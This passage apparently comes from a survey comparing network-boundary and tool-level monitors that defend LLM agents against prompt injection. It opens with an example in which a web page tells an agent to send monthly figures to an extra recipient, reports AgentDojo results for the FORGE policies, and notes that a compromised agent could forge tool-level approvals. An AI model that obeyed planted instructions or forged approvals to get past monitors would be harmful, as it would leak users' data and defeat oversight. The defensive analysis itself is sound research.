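Suppose a user asks an agent to send the month's figures to the company's accountant, and a web page contains an instruction to send them to somebody else as well. The agent makes two nearly identical requests to the same mail service. A network traffic monitor receives both, but neither request identifies the instruction that led to it. Kairos can check whether each address appears in the user's task, but the user wrote only "the accountant". Unless the policy names the company's address book as a trusted source, Kairos has to defer both requests and rely on a person or another model to work out which one the user wanted.

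Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. A policy at the boundary can refer to files, destinations and values, but not to a tool's name or the purpose of each argument, so it can express fewer rules.

A monitor at the tool level has more information than one below it. Agenra can require that an email's recipient address come from a particular directory lookup, that its text come from the tool that removes private fields, and that the agent send it only once. Palumbo and colleagues argue that the same email may be safe if it depends on a public document and unsafe if it also depends on a secret. They want some actions to require an approval from the current session, and a single request doesn't show whether that approval was given. They criticise sandboxes as too coarse, since blocking all outside email also blocks legitimate work. That criticism applies less to Kairos, which checks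 each effect separately.

The FORGE team's own tests suggest that the extra detail lets an agent complete more ordinary tasks while keeping successful attacks rare. The team ran two policies on AgentDojo, along with a standard protection that repeats the user's request. The agent completed 33% of its ordinary tasks under a policy that blocked consequential actions once it had read untrusted content. It completed 63% when the policy instead examined where each action's arguments came from. Both policies kept successful attacks below 1%, compared with 14% when the agent had only the repeated request. But the agent completed 84% of its tasks without FORGE, so even the more detailed policy blocked a lot of legitimate work. These figures don't show whether FORGE is better than Kairos, because the two teams used different models and attacks.

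The Linux developers faced a similar trade-off and put their hooks where the kernel has both the file and the details of the request. Agents have no equally convenient place for a check, because the connection between a user's instruction and a network request forms inside the model.

Hempel and colleagues regard the two kinds of monitor as complementary. A developer could write detailed rules for the known tools and use a boundary like Kairos's for everything else, so that the proxy would still check requests from a tool nobody remembered to wrap. But the boundary could not trust a message from inside the virtual machine that a tool-level check had approved a request. An attacker who controlled the agent could forge that message, much as someone could forge a confirmation in Google's ADK. The tool-level check would have to run outside the virtual machine, and the boundary would have to match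 each approval to the exact request. Hempel and colleagues did not test this combination.
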